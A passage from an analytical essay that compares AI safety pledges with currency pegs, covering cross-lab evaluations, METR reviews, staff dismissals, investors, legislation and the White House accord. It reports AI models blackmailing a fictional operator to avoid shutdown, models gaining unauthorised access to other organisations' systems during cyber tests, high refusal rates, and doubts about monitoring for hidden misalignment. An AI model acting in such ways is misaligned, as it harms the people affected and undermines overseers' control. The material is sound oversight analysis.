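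Speculators are effective testers because being wrong costs them little, being right pays well, and everyone sees the result. A trader whose bet succeeds gets paid without having to persuade anybody. Borrowing also helps, because in Pathak and Tirole's model, traders who can't sell borrowed currency can attack only with the local assets they already own.

Nobody who might test an AI safety pledge meets all three conditions:

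| Possible tester | Is being wrong cheap? | Do they profit if the pledge fails? | Does everyone see the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals releasing stronger models | Yes, they would release them anyway | Usually not | Only if the developer changes its pledge openly |
| Rivals testing each other's models | Yes | Slightly, if the other company looks bad | Only if they publish |
| Outside evaluators | Yes, unless they lose their access | No | The conclusions, but often not the evidence |
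| Staff | No, they may lose their jobs | No | Only if they go public |
| Investors | Yes | Only if the shares fall | They see the price, but not the reason for it |
| Customers | Fairly | No | Rarely |
| Campaigners and journalists | Fairly | A little, in attention | Yes, but they can't see much from outside |

### Rivals do better when the pledge holds

A rival tests a developer's safety pledge by releasing a stronger model, so that the developer loses more customers if it keeps holding back. But unlike a speculator, who profits when a peg breaks, the rival profits mostly when the pledge holds.

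Suppose developer A's pledge obliges it to delay a model for three months, and developer B earns an extra $300 million from customers who would otherwise have gone to A. B would lose that money if A broke its pledge, so B would like A to keep its word. B has the same preference in the pause game, where it does better if A pauses, whether B itself pauses or races.

B still puts pressure on A's pledge, but only as a side effect of competing for customers. Currency traders look for the weakest peg and attack it when it is most vulnerable, but B releases its model when it is ready, whether A's pledge is weak or strong.

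B does have a reason to expose a secret breach. If A says it is holding back but secretly carries on, B loses its $300 million and would want A stopped. Rivals could therefore be eager to look for breaches, and they understand the technology. But they can't see inside A's data centres, and people would discount an accusation from a competitor.

B's incentives change if A's conduct can release B from a promise of its own. OpenAI's 2025 framework and Anthropic's current policy both contain such clauses. Suppose B has promised safeguards that cost it $400 million over the same three months, and may drop them if A drops its own. A's breach then costs B $300 million in sales but saves it $400 million, so B gains $100 million overall and has a reason to look for faults in A's safeguards.

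This is the closest a rival comes to being a speculator, but B would not be a trustworthy one. A trader profits only if the currency falls, whereas B needs only a plausible argument that A's safeguards are inadequate, because B itself judges whether its clause applies. If A has a similar clause, it can then point to B's weaker safeguards and relax its own again. Both companies could keep weakening their safeguards this way without breaking their pledges. Outsiders should therefore ask what an accuser's own pledge would let it do if the accusation were true.

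### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Rivals can also test each other directly. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. Each company relaxed some of the outer safeguards on its own models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. Both published their findings that August.

Anthropic's *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025) covered four OpenAI models. One of them, o3, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Anthropic's models to help simulated users with harmful requests, such as planning an attack. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional operator to avoid being shut down.

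In OpenAI's companion report, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at putting their developer's instructions ahead of a user's conflicting ones, but worse than o3 at resisting some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules). In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes.

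Each company had developed its tests mainly on its own models, many of the scenarios were artificial, and neither company presented the results as an exact comparison. Testing each other might also encourage leniency, since each company knows the other is about to publish. That doesn't seem to have been a serious problem here, because both reported unflattering findings about the other and Anthropic rated a competitor's model at least as highly as its own.

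The main limit of these tests for judging pledges, though, is that they covered only the models. Neither company checked whether the other had applied its capability thresholds honestly or protected its model weights. A model's behavior in a test doesn't necessarily show whether its developer has kept its commitments.

A rival also needs the developer's permission to keep testing, whereas a currency trader can bet against a peg without the central bank's permission. In August 2025, Wired reported in *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access for breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations, but that was its own choice.

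OpenAI and Anthropic described the exercise as a pilot, and cross-testing doesn't seem to have become routine since. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Elon Musk was calling for the main American developers and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" to let competitors test their models before release. That would be more useful than the 2025 exercise, because a bad result could still delay a release. It would also give each company a say in when its competitors' products came out, which is a good reason to have somebody else make that decision.

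### What METR saw, and what the public saw

Outside evaluators don't have a rival's conflict of interest. The most prominent is METR, which ran a pilot assessment in February and March 2026 of the risk from AI agents that companies use internally, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

In October 2026 METR reviewed the part on misalignment in the risk report that Anthropic had published in August. A model is misaligned when it pursues goals its developer didn't intend. The *Risk Report* (2026) argues that Anthropic's models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company would probably contain much of the harm if a model did misbehave. It concludes that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July.

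Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked that conclusion for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

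Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. That basis is less reassuring because the models keep getting more capable. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

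If an assessment's method would have missed a problem, its failure to find one is weak evidence that there isn't one. Suppose, for illustration, that an assessment finds low risk 90% of the time when the risk is low, but also 70% of the time when it is high. By Bayes' rule, an observer who starts at even odds should be only 56% confident that the risk is low after such a finding.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

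Something similar happened with the report's section on automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In both examples, the public version was more reassuring, and only someone with access to both versions could have noticed the difference. Two examples don't show that Anthropic redacts to look better, and it may have had good reasons each time.

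METR has since gained more access. Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team, according to a Japanese news site (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic can't veto publication of METR's risk analysis. It can redact confidential information, but METR may disclose that material was redacted and whether any findings depended significantly on it.

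### Can METR act as a check?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR lacks independence, staff and authority. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some such employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to recuse itself.

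METR's record so far suggests that it is willing to criticise Anthropic, although the worry about its independence is reasonable. It has published several conclusions unfavourable to Anthropic. In May, for instance, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR also took no payment for its autumn assessment of Anthropic's research speed, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. But none of METR's findings would have forced Anthropic to stop anything, so its willingness to report a finding that would cost Anthropic a lot of money remains untested.

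The worry about staffing is stronger. Bot Mutiny reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on that assessment for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. Even the company's own researchers disagreed about the answer.

The biggest difference between speculators and outside testers is authority. A speculator who is right about a weak peg can help break it, while METR can only publish its findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as a requirement that companies fix the problems testers find. METR also risks losing access if it is too aggressive, because companies grant access voluntarily and can withdraw it.

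Even an evaluator with complete access and legal powers would have to rely on judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that plans to "verify" and "audit" safety may be premature given the state of the science. Companies don't usually make standardised claims that evaluators could clearly prove or disprove, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

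Outside evaluators can help even before they find anything. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff assembling transcripts for METR in August came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. It might not have found the January incident if it hadn't been preparing to show its records to an outside evaluator.

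### Staff risk their jobs

Employees know far more than outsiders about whether a company is keeping its promises, but they also have the most to lose by speaking up. Suppose a researcher has $3 million in shares that depend on staying at the company, and thinks there is a 10% chance of being fired for raising a concern with an outsider. The expected loss is $300,000 and the researcher gains nothing financially by being right, so a trader would not take the same bet.

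On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press described the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

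The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reports being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, but says that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because both would look much the same to the public. A company that works with evaluators still has secrets to protect, and a well-meaning safety researcher could mishandle them. But a company that wanted to keep evaluators from learning too much could also cite a confidentiality rule.

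The dismissals probably make staff more cautious even if OpenAI's account is correct. Colleagues who don't know exactly what the three did can't tell what is allowed, so their safest response is to say less to evaluators. That would also weaken the outside checks, because evaluators depend on staff to explain what they are looking at. METR, for example, held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees for its autumn assessment. OpenAI could limit the damage by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell evaluators and letting somebody independent review its investigation.

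### What a share price can reveal

Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 created a new group of possible testers. Investors who think the company is heading for trouble can now sell shares they own or have borrowed, much as a speculator sells borrowed crowns. They need not lose much money if they are wrong, and the share price is public.

But a broken pledge might not make the shares fall. Suppose keeping the pledge would reduce the company's value by 5%, because of delays, and breaking it would reduce it by 3%, because of lost trust. Anyone who learned that the company was about to break the pledge should then buy the shares, expecting a gain of about 2%. If the figures were reversed, they should sell. A devaluation, by contrast, always lowers the price of the currency, because the promise was about that price.

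Even if investors agreed on the direction, the effect would be hard to see. If breaking the pledge would move the shares by 2%, and investors' estimate of the chance of a breach rose from 20% to 40%, the shares should move by 0.4%. They rose by about 7% the morning after Anthropic announced its six-week delay, amid other news. An increase in doubt that would double the interest gap on a pegged currency could easily be hidden by ordinary daily changes in the share price.

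Investors who did object would also have little say, because the founders and the company's trust hold nearly all the voting power. These investors could sell their shares, but that wouldn't use up anything Anthropic needs to keep its pledge. Selling would hurt the company mainly if it wanted to raise more money or if employees began to worry about the value of their own shares.

A stock listing may help more through lawsuits than through the share price. In the United States, shareholders can sue a company that misled them about something important, and their lawyers often work for a share of the proceeds, which gives them a financial reason to look for broken promises. But they need to show a false statement and a loss to shareholders, so their case would be weak if the shares rose when the company dropped its pledge. Anthropic has also described its roadmap as goals rather than hard commitments,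 which would make it harder to argue that a missed goal had misled anyone.

A contract tied directly to a pledge would give a clearer signal. Suppose traders could buy a contract that paid $1 if Anthropic failed to publish its next risk report within six months. A price of 5 cents would suggest roughly a 5% chance of failure. That price is about the closest equivalent a pledge could have to the interest gap on a currency. A contract on whether Anthropic's safeguards were "adequate" would be much less useful, because traders would be betting on how someone else interpreted the word.

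### Do customers punish a weakened pledge?

There is little evidence that investors punish AI developers for dropping safety pledges. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, months before it had a public share price, so there was no market reaction to observe. The clearest reaction since then has come from researchers and protesters, who objected more to Anthropic's pace than to the wording of its policy. Investors' response to the six-week delay suggests that they can tolerate some restraint, but it doesn't show that they would punish a lack of it.

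All four leading developers in the AI Safety Index had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause. If customers had left the first company to do this, the others would have had a strong reason not to follow. They may have misjudged customers' reaction, or expected it later, but they more likely expected no serious loss of business.

Customers have little reason to enforce a safety pledge. A business that changes AI supplier has to rewrite software and retrain staff, and it gets only a tiny part of the benefit if its old supplier then becomes more careful. It may even prefer a supplier with weaker pledges, because new models arrive sooner and refuse fewer requests.

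Public criticism sometimes works better. In October 2026 the campaigner Nathan Calvin published a list of complaints about Anthropic, and Amodei replied at length, as Mowshowitz recounts. One complaint was about a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed the cybersecurity incidents on a "misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better. But he defended removing the pause pledge as necessary for flexibility. Embarrassment seems to have led Anthropic to correct the letter but not to restore the pledge, which demanded more of the company.

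Amodei also wrote that a company of Anthropic's size should face harsh criticism almost every day, and that the public benefits from people whose job is to scrutinise it. Some campaigners and journalists are paid to look for broken promises, but they earn much the same whether or not they find one, and they mostly have to work from what companies publish.

### Too much pressure and too little scrutiny

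Currency traders make a peg more expensive to keep, and they also show everyone when it looks weak. AI developers face plenty of pressure whenever a rival releases a better model, but much less scrutiny. A developer may therefore break its safety pledge under pressure without anyone noticing.

The government that gained 5 by breaking its promise, and lost 8.55 if people noticed, would keep the promise only if it thought it had at least a 58% chance of getting caught. A reputation that would protect a currency peg may therefore fail to protect a safety pledge, even if the developer values its reputation as much as the government does.

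Anthropic's filters against biological weapons show how long a gap in a safeguard can go unnoticed. The company began using them in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They were the main safeguard in one of the best examples of a developer accepting a burden to keep its pledge. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on chats by the company's contractors from the start until April 2026.

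The gap may have done no harm, since contractors are presumably much less likely than the general public to include someone trying to build a weapon. It also looks like a mistake rather than a decision to cheat. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic hadn't noticed it earlier either. But the public learned of it only because Anthropic disclosed it, in a 186-page document. The Next Web points out that even then, most coverage led with the change in the misalignment rating.

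More scrutiny would also do some harm. Speculators sometimes break pegs that would otherwise have survived, and people who could profit from accusing AI developers would make some false accusations. But a false alarm about a peg can drain reserves within hours, whereas a false accusation against a developer takes up some of its time and embarrasses it, and a developer with good records can show that it kept its word. Safety pledges would therefore benefit from many more people looking for breaches, even if some of them turned out to be wrong.

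A developer could attract testers by offering a reward to anyone who proved that it had broken a pledge. Anthropic already promises to maintain similar rewards, called bug bounties, for outsiders who find ways around its filters. A reward for proving a broken pledge would also resemble the version of Miller's proposal for Hong Kong in which the government gives the insurance away. A developer that expected to keep its word would expect to pay very little, but the reward would give outsiders a reason to catch one that planned to cut corners.

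A developer that offered a bounty for proof of a broken pledge would have to let someone else judge the claims, and let its own staff and contractors collect the reward without losing their jobs. A bounty would do little for a promise to make a "strong argument" about catastrophic risk, because nobody could prove a breach. It would suit a promise to run a filter, because the filter either ran on a given chat or didn't. Over eleven months and 133 million chats, a contractor with a reason to check might well have noticed that the filter wasn't running.

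## Laws, auditors and agreements that make a promise harder to abandon

Catching a developer that breaks its pledge does little good unless the breach has consequences for the developer. Some governments have made a currency peg harder to leave by writing it into law. Argentina's is the best-known legal peg that failed. Other governments have made their pegs easier to keep by getting other countries to help defend them. Denmark has a peg of this kind, and it has lasted.

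### How a currency board works

An ordinary central bank can create money at will, but a currency board issues pesos only in exchange for dollars and converts them back on demand. It therefore can't cover the government's deficit by printing money, the practice that breaks the peg in Krugman's model. If many people swap pesos for dollars, the supply of pesos shrinks and interest rates rise, without any official having to choose between the peg and the economy.

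The board holds a dollar for every peso it issues, so it can redeem all of them. But its reserves may not cover bank deposits. Suppose the board has issued 100 pesos and holds $100, while people have 400 pesos in bank accounts. If they all try to convert their deposits to dollars, the board has only a quarter of what they need, and it can't create pesos to rescue the banks.

A finance minister can devalue a currency with an ordinary peg over a weekend, but leaving a currency board usually requires changing a law. This makes leaving slower and more public, though the legislature that passed the law can repeal it.

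### Argentina, 1991 to 2002

Prices in Argentina rose by 27% in February 1991. In March its Congress passed the Convertibility Law, which pegged the currency to the dollar from April. After a change of banknotes in 1992, one peso was worth one dollar.

Argentina's convertibility law was looser than a textbook currency board. Dollar reserves had to back only two-thirds of the monetary base, and the government's own dollar bonds, valued at market prices, could back the rest, according to Dominguez and Tesar's *International Borrowing and Macroeconomic Performance in Argentina* (2005). Such bonds lose value when investors doubt the government, so this part of the backing was weakest when it was most needed.

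At first the peg worked well. Monthly inflation had fallen to 2.8% by May 1991, and the economy grew by nearly 6% a year on average until 1998. In 1995 a crisis in Mexico frightened investors away from Latin America. Argentina's reserves fell by 18% in six months and its economy shrank, but the government kept the peg and growth returned the next year. In October 1998 the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) called the country's recent experience "exemplary".

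Argentina had meanwhile made its peg more painful to leave. The government borrowed in dollars, allowed contracts in dollars and adopted banking rules that favoured dollars over pesos. It avoided borrowing in pesos partly because that would have looked like preparing for a devaluation. By 2001, more than 80% of time deposits were in dollars. Many of the companies and households with dollar debts earned their income in pesos, so a devaluation would ruin them.

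Dominguez and Tesar describe a vicious circle in which each increase in the exit cost made investors more afraid of an exit, and the government responded by raising the cost again. The formula for the interest gap shows how this can happen. Suppose investors see a 10% chance of a devaluation that would cost them 20%, so they want 2 extra percentage points of interest. The government then encourages more dollar debt, which cuts the chance of a devaluation to 6%. But a devaluation would now bankrupt so many borrowers that investors would lose 50%, so they want 3 extra points even though the promise has become more credible.

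From 1998 Argentina had a run of bad luck. Russia defaulted, Brazil devalued, export prices fell and the dollar rose. Argentina couldn't devalue in response, so it had to wait for wages and prices to fall. These yearly figures come from the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, which reviewed the fund's part in the crisis:

| Year | Economic growth | Public debt, share of GDP | Reserves at year end | Pesos per dollar at year end |
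|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 3.8% | 41% | $24.8 billion | 1.0 |
| 1999 | −3.4% | 48% | $26.3 billion | 1.0 |
| 2000 | −0.8% | 51% | $25.1 billion | 1.0 |
| 2001 | −4.4% | 62% | $14.6 billion | 1.0 |
| 2002 | −10.9% | not given | $10.5 billion | 3.4 |

The law also had gaps. It stopped the central bank from printing pesos freely, but the federal government and the provinces could still pay their bills with small-denomination bonds that people could use to pay taxes. By December 2001 these bonds were worth more than 24% of the pesos in circulation. That April, the authorities had also changed the central bank's charter to let it lend to banks without limit against government securities, which effectively ended the backing rule.

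Between July and November 2001, Argentines withdrew more than $15 billion from their banks. On December 3 the government limited withdrawals to 250 pesos a week. The president resigned on December 20, and in January 2002 Argentina abandoned the peg. It also converted dollar accounts into pesos by decree. Someone with $10,000 in the bank got 14,000 pesos, worth about $4,100 at the end of the year, before an adjustment for inflation. The banks lost heavily too, because a $10,000 debt became a debt of only 10,000 pesos. By the end of 2002, output had fallen by nearly 20% since 1998 and unemployment had passed 20%.

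### Why a high exit cost can make failure worse

Under the exit-cost rule, a government keeps its peg as long as the loss from keeping it is smaller than the loss from leaving, C. Suppose conditions turn against the peg permanently, so that keeping it causes a loss of 10 in the first year, 20 in the second, and so on. The government leaves as soon as the year's loss would exceed C.

| Cost of leaving (C) | When the government leaves | Losses before it leaves | Total, including C |
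|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Start of year 3 | 30 | 55 |
| 45 | Start of year 5 | 100 | 145 |

If the trouble lasts only two years, neither government leaves, and the higher C does no harm and may even help, since people trust the peg more. But if the trouble is permanent, the higher C postpones the failure by two years and more than doubles the damage. If C starts at 25 and rises by 10 every year, it stays above the loss from keeping the peg, so the government never chooses to leave. The peg then lasts until something else breaks, as the banks did in Argentina.

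The IMF evaluators likewise concluded that delay can greatly raise the eventual cost of a crisis. They criticised the fund for supporting a risky strategy without an exit plan, and recommended that in future it set "stop-loss rules" at the start for deciding when a strategy has failed.

Hanke and Schuler, who defend currency boards, question in *What went wrong in Argentina?* (2002) whether the country ever had an orthodox one. A stricter law would have closed some of the gaps, but it wouldn't have stopped Brazil from devaluing, made Argentine wages fall faster or kept people from borrowing dollars. De la Torre, Levy Yeyati and Schmukler conclude in *Living and Dying with Hard Pegs* (2016) that the board brought stable prices and more lending but not disciplined government spending.

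The risk of locking in the wrong promise is probably greater for AI. Anthropic has repeatedly revised its threshold for automated research, and a law that fixed an early version could have bound every developer to a bad test. It is safer to attach large penalties to duties that should still make sense in five years, such as reporting accidents and letting auditors in, and to set out in advance how technical requirements can change.

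### Denmark's friends, finances and politics

The Danish krone has kept the same central rate since January 12, 1987, first against the German mark and then against the euro. Denmark has its own central bank and could devalue at any time, so its peg is softer than Argentina's was, but it has already lasted nearly four times as long.

One possible reason is outside support. Under the European system for linking currencies to the euro, the usual band is 15% either side of the central rate. Denmark has agreed a narrower band of 2.25% with the European Central Bank (ECB) and the euro countries. According to the figures in Danmarks Nationalbank's *Learn about inflation, interest rates and the fixed exchange rate policy*, this keeps the euro between about 7.29 and 7.63 kroner. If the krone fell to the bottom of its band, the ECB would be expected to buy it with euros, which the ECB can create in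 unlimited amounts.

Another is sound public finances. Danish law limits the structural deficit (the deficit excluding the effects of booms and slumps) to half a percent of GDP, and public debt is only a little over 40% of GDP. The government therefore has no need to print money and can borrow in a crisis, which Argentina couldn't do.

Political agreement may also matter. When traders attacked Europe's linked currencies in 1992 and 1993, Sweden and Norway gave up their pegs. Danmarks Nationalbank's *Denmark's fixed exchange rate policy* (2017) recounts that the Danish government and central bank agreed to defend theirs, even though this required intervening heavily and raising interest rates steeply.

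Eichengreen (2023), in *The Danish Problem*, considered these explanations and several others and found none of them entirely satisfactory. The krone has never come near the edge of its band since the euro began, and the ECB doesn't seem to have intervened. Before the euro, Germany's Bundesbank was supposed to help defend linked currencies, but it reserved the right to refuse when this conflicted with its own goals. Good public finances don't prevent recessions, and Danish unemployment rose to 8% after the financial crisis of 2008. Even the reserves, at about €65 billion plus a €24 billion credit line with the ECB, are small compared with short-term foreign debts of about €235 billion.

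Eichengreen thinks these things together help, but the peg ultimately depends on the credibility of Denmark's commitment to it. He admits this isn't much of an explanation, because it doesn't explain where the credibility came from. His best suggestions are Denmark's long record and its tradition of political moderation and cooperation.

Denmark's record of keeping its peg did help in early 2015, when Switzerland dropped its floor and traders bet that Denmark would let its currency rise too. The Danish central bank bought three times as many foreign assets in two months as it had in the year from mid-2011, during the euro crisis. Denmark had kept its peg for more than 30 years and Switzerland had kept its floor for under four, so Danish officials may have felt they had more to lose. The Danish bank also risked smaller losses by continuing, because its balance sheet was 25% of GDP, against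 roughly 80% in Switzerland.

Some economists think Denmark should remove doubt about its peg by giving up the krone. An article published by the LSE (2015) argued that keeping the currency makes sense only if Denmark wants the option to devalue, and that this option invites attacks that could force a devaluation. Denmark has not been forced to devalue so far, but a peg can loosen without breaking. FXStreet's *Danish Krone* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the krone was at its weakest against the euro since 1999, and that strategists at the bank Nordea suggested the central bank had quietly changed the level at which it intervenes.

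### The White House accord

The newest collective promise on AI safety has no legal force. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a deliberately light-touch, one-page document.

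The companies promised to adopt robust internal controls, set up an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor to check that the controls work, and have a board committee read the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) points out that the companies were already doing some of this or had already promised to. Keeping those parts of the accord will therefore be weak evidence of how they would treat a promise that was harder to keep.

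Trump called the accord "morally binding". There is no penalty for missing its dates, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. A company that ignored the accord could still bring on stricter rules, because the text says that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But neither a company nor anyone relying on its promise can tell how likely these consequences are.

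The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the task force and the companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
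| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet as a committee and check that the company is complying |

The dates are an improvement. By New Year's Day, anyone should be able to ask a company for the name of its auditor. But the auditors have no deadline to finish, so a company could hire one on December 31 and meet its promise even if the audit is never completed. The board meeting is only an aim, and the minimum standards are internal, so a company could set them low enough to pass easily. The dates also leave open who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor may see, whether the public will learn the results, and what a company must do if they are bad.

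The most important gap is that outside reviewers may be unable to make a developer act on their findings. METR found weaknesses in a developer's case for safety but could not make it change anything. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, told the Associated Press that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies.

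### Laws in California, New York and the European Union

Three laws turn parts of AI companies' safety policies into legal duties. According to GovAI, those policies served as a foundation for all three laws, so the early voluntary pledges had some value even where companies later weakened them.

| Law | What the largest developers must do | Maximum fine | May a developer rewrite its framework? |
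|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | Yes, if it publishes any major change, with reasons, within 30 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same, but with incident reports due within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Yes, on similar terms |
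| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, but the duties in the Act stay the same |

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It bars them from publishing one policy and secretly following another. It also protects whistleblowers, which helps because secret breaches are hard for outsiders to detect. But a developer may still weaken its policy openly, as long as it explains the change within a month. A similar currency law would let a government set any exchange rate it liked, provided it kept to the published rate and explained each change by the same deadline.

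The European rules leave developers less room to abandon a promise, because the AI Act itself requires them to reduce severe risks. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign it agree to write a safety framework, define in advance which risks they would accept, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. That last commitment is the closest any of these laws comes to a pause pledge. A developer can refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but it must then show that it complies with the Act in some other way. A developer that signs can set its own definition of acceptable risk, though the European Commission's AI Office can question it.

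The size of the fines matters as well. Suppose a developer with a yearly turnover of €50 billion would lose €300 million by delaying a model for three months. A fine of $1 million is far too small to deter it from releasing on time. A European fine could reach €1.5 billion, which would outweigh the €300 million if the developer saw more than a 20% chance of paying it. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. In California the main penalty would be indirect, because a proven violation would make headlines and help shareholders who wanted to sue.

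There is little enforcement so far to judge these measures by. New York's law hasn't taken effect, and the Commission gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026. In California, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged in February that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. Whoever was right, the dispute shows that it is harder to prove a company has broken its own policy when the policy is vague.

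Companies can also choose what to put in the document that binds them. GovAI notes that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, and OpenAI has a similar document. The duty to comply may therefore not cover a promise that appears only in a company's voluntary policy. Argentina's Convertibility Law had a similar gap because it bound the central bank but not the provinces. The US Congress could also override both state laws, just as Argentina's Congress could undo the Convertibility Law.

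### Who can stop Anthropic from inside

A company can also bind itself by giving a veto to people who gain nothing from breaking its promises. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust each have a veto over risk reports that rely on rivals' behaviour. The strength of this protection depends on who chooses the veto holders and what they stand to lose.

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public describes who controls the company, as Fortune explained in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026). Anthropic's trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The seven co-founders hold, through a company of their own, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, so they can outvote all other shareholders combined.

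This arrangement removes one temptation. Investors who want a model released sooner can complain or sell their shares, but they can't replace the board. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing their vote. If a delay cut the share price by 5%, a founder with $10 billion in shares would lose $500 million, compared with $100 million after giving away 80% of them.

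But the founders are among the people who made the promises, and protection from investors leaves them freer to keep a pledge or to drop one. Their control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust is the only real check on them, because it could elect directors who would refuse to approve a risky decision. Its power has no end date, but the rules behind it can be amended, and it hasn't yet publicly blocked a major release. It is in a similar position to an independent central bank that hasn't yet had a serious dispute with the government.

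GovAI suggests that Anthropic also promise to get the board's approval before deploying any model above a set capability level. The current rule applies only if the company first concludes that it is relying on its rivals' behaviour. A rule tied to the model's capability would be harder to avoid and would add little burden.

### Which joint proposals resemble support for a peg?

A promise to hold a currency peg is easier to keep when another central bank helps defend the currency. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent would be rivals that slow down when it does. Three proposals from 2026 are meant to bring this about in different ways.

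In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter isn't binding, but the tools could make later agreements possible, because countries can't keep a joint promise if they can't check one another. Managers can also see from the signatures that many of their staff would support a slowdown.

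In November 2026, Amodei proposed a law for frontier developers. It includes a wait before a much stronger model helps to build the next, as well as compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block training that it judged too risky, though Amodei opposes a general pause. A law like this would be closer to a hard peg imposed on every country at once than to voluntary support. It would make the promise harder to break and, because competitors would face the same delay, easier to keep.

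OpenAI's proposal for shared limits is closest to mutual support. Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. An agreement on shared limits could be enough if pausing is a stag hunt, where each developer prefers to pause as long as the others do. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, each developer gains by continuing even when the others pause, so they would also need the force of law that Amodei's plan provides.

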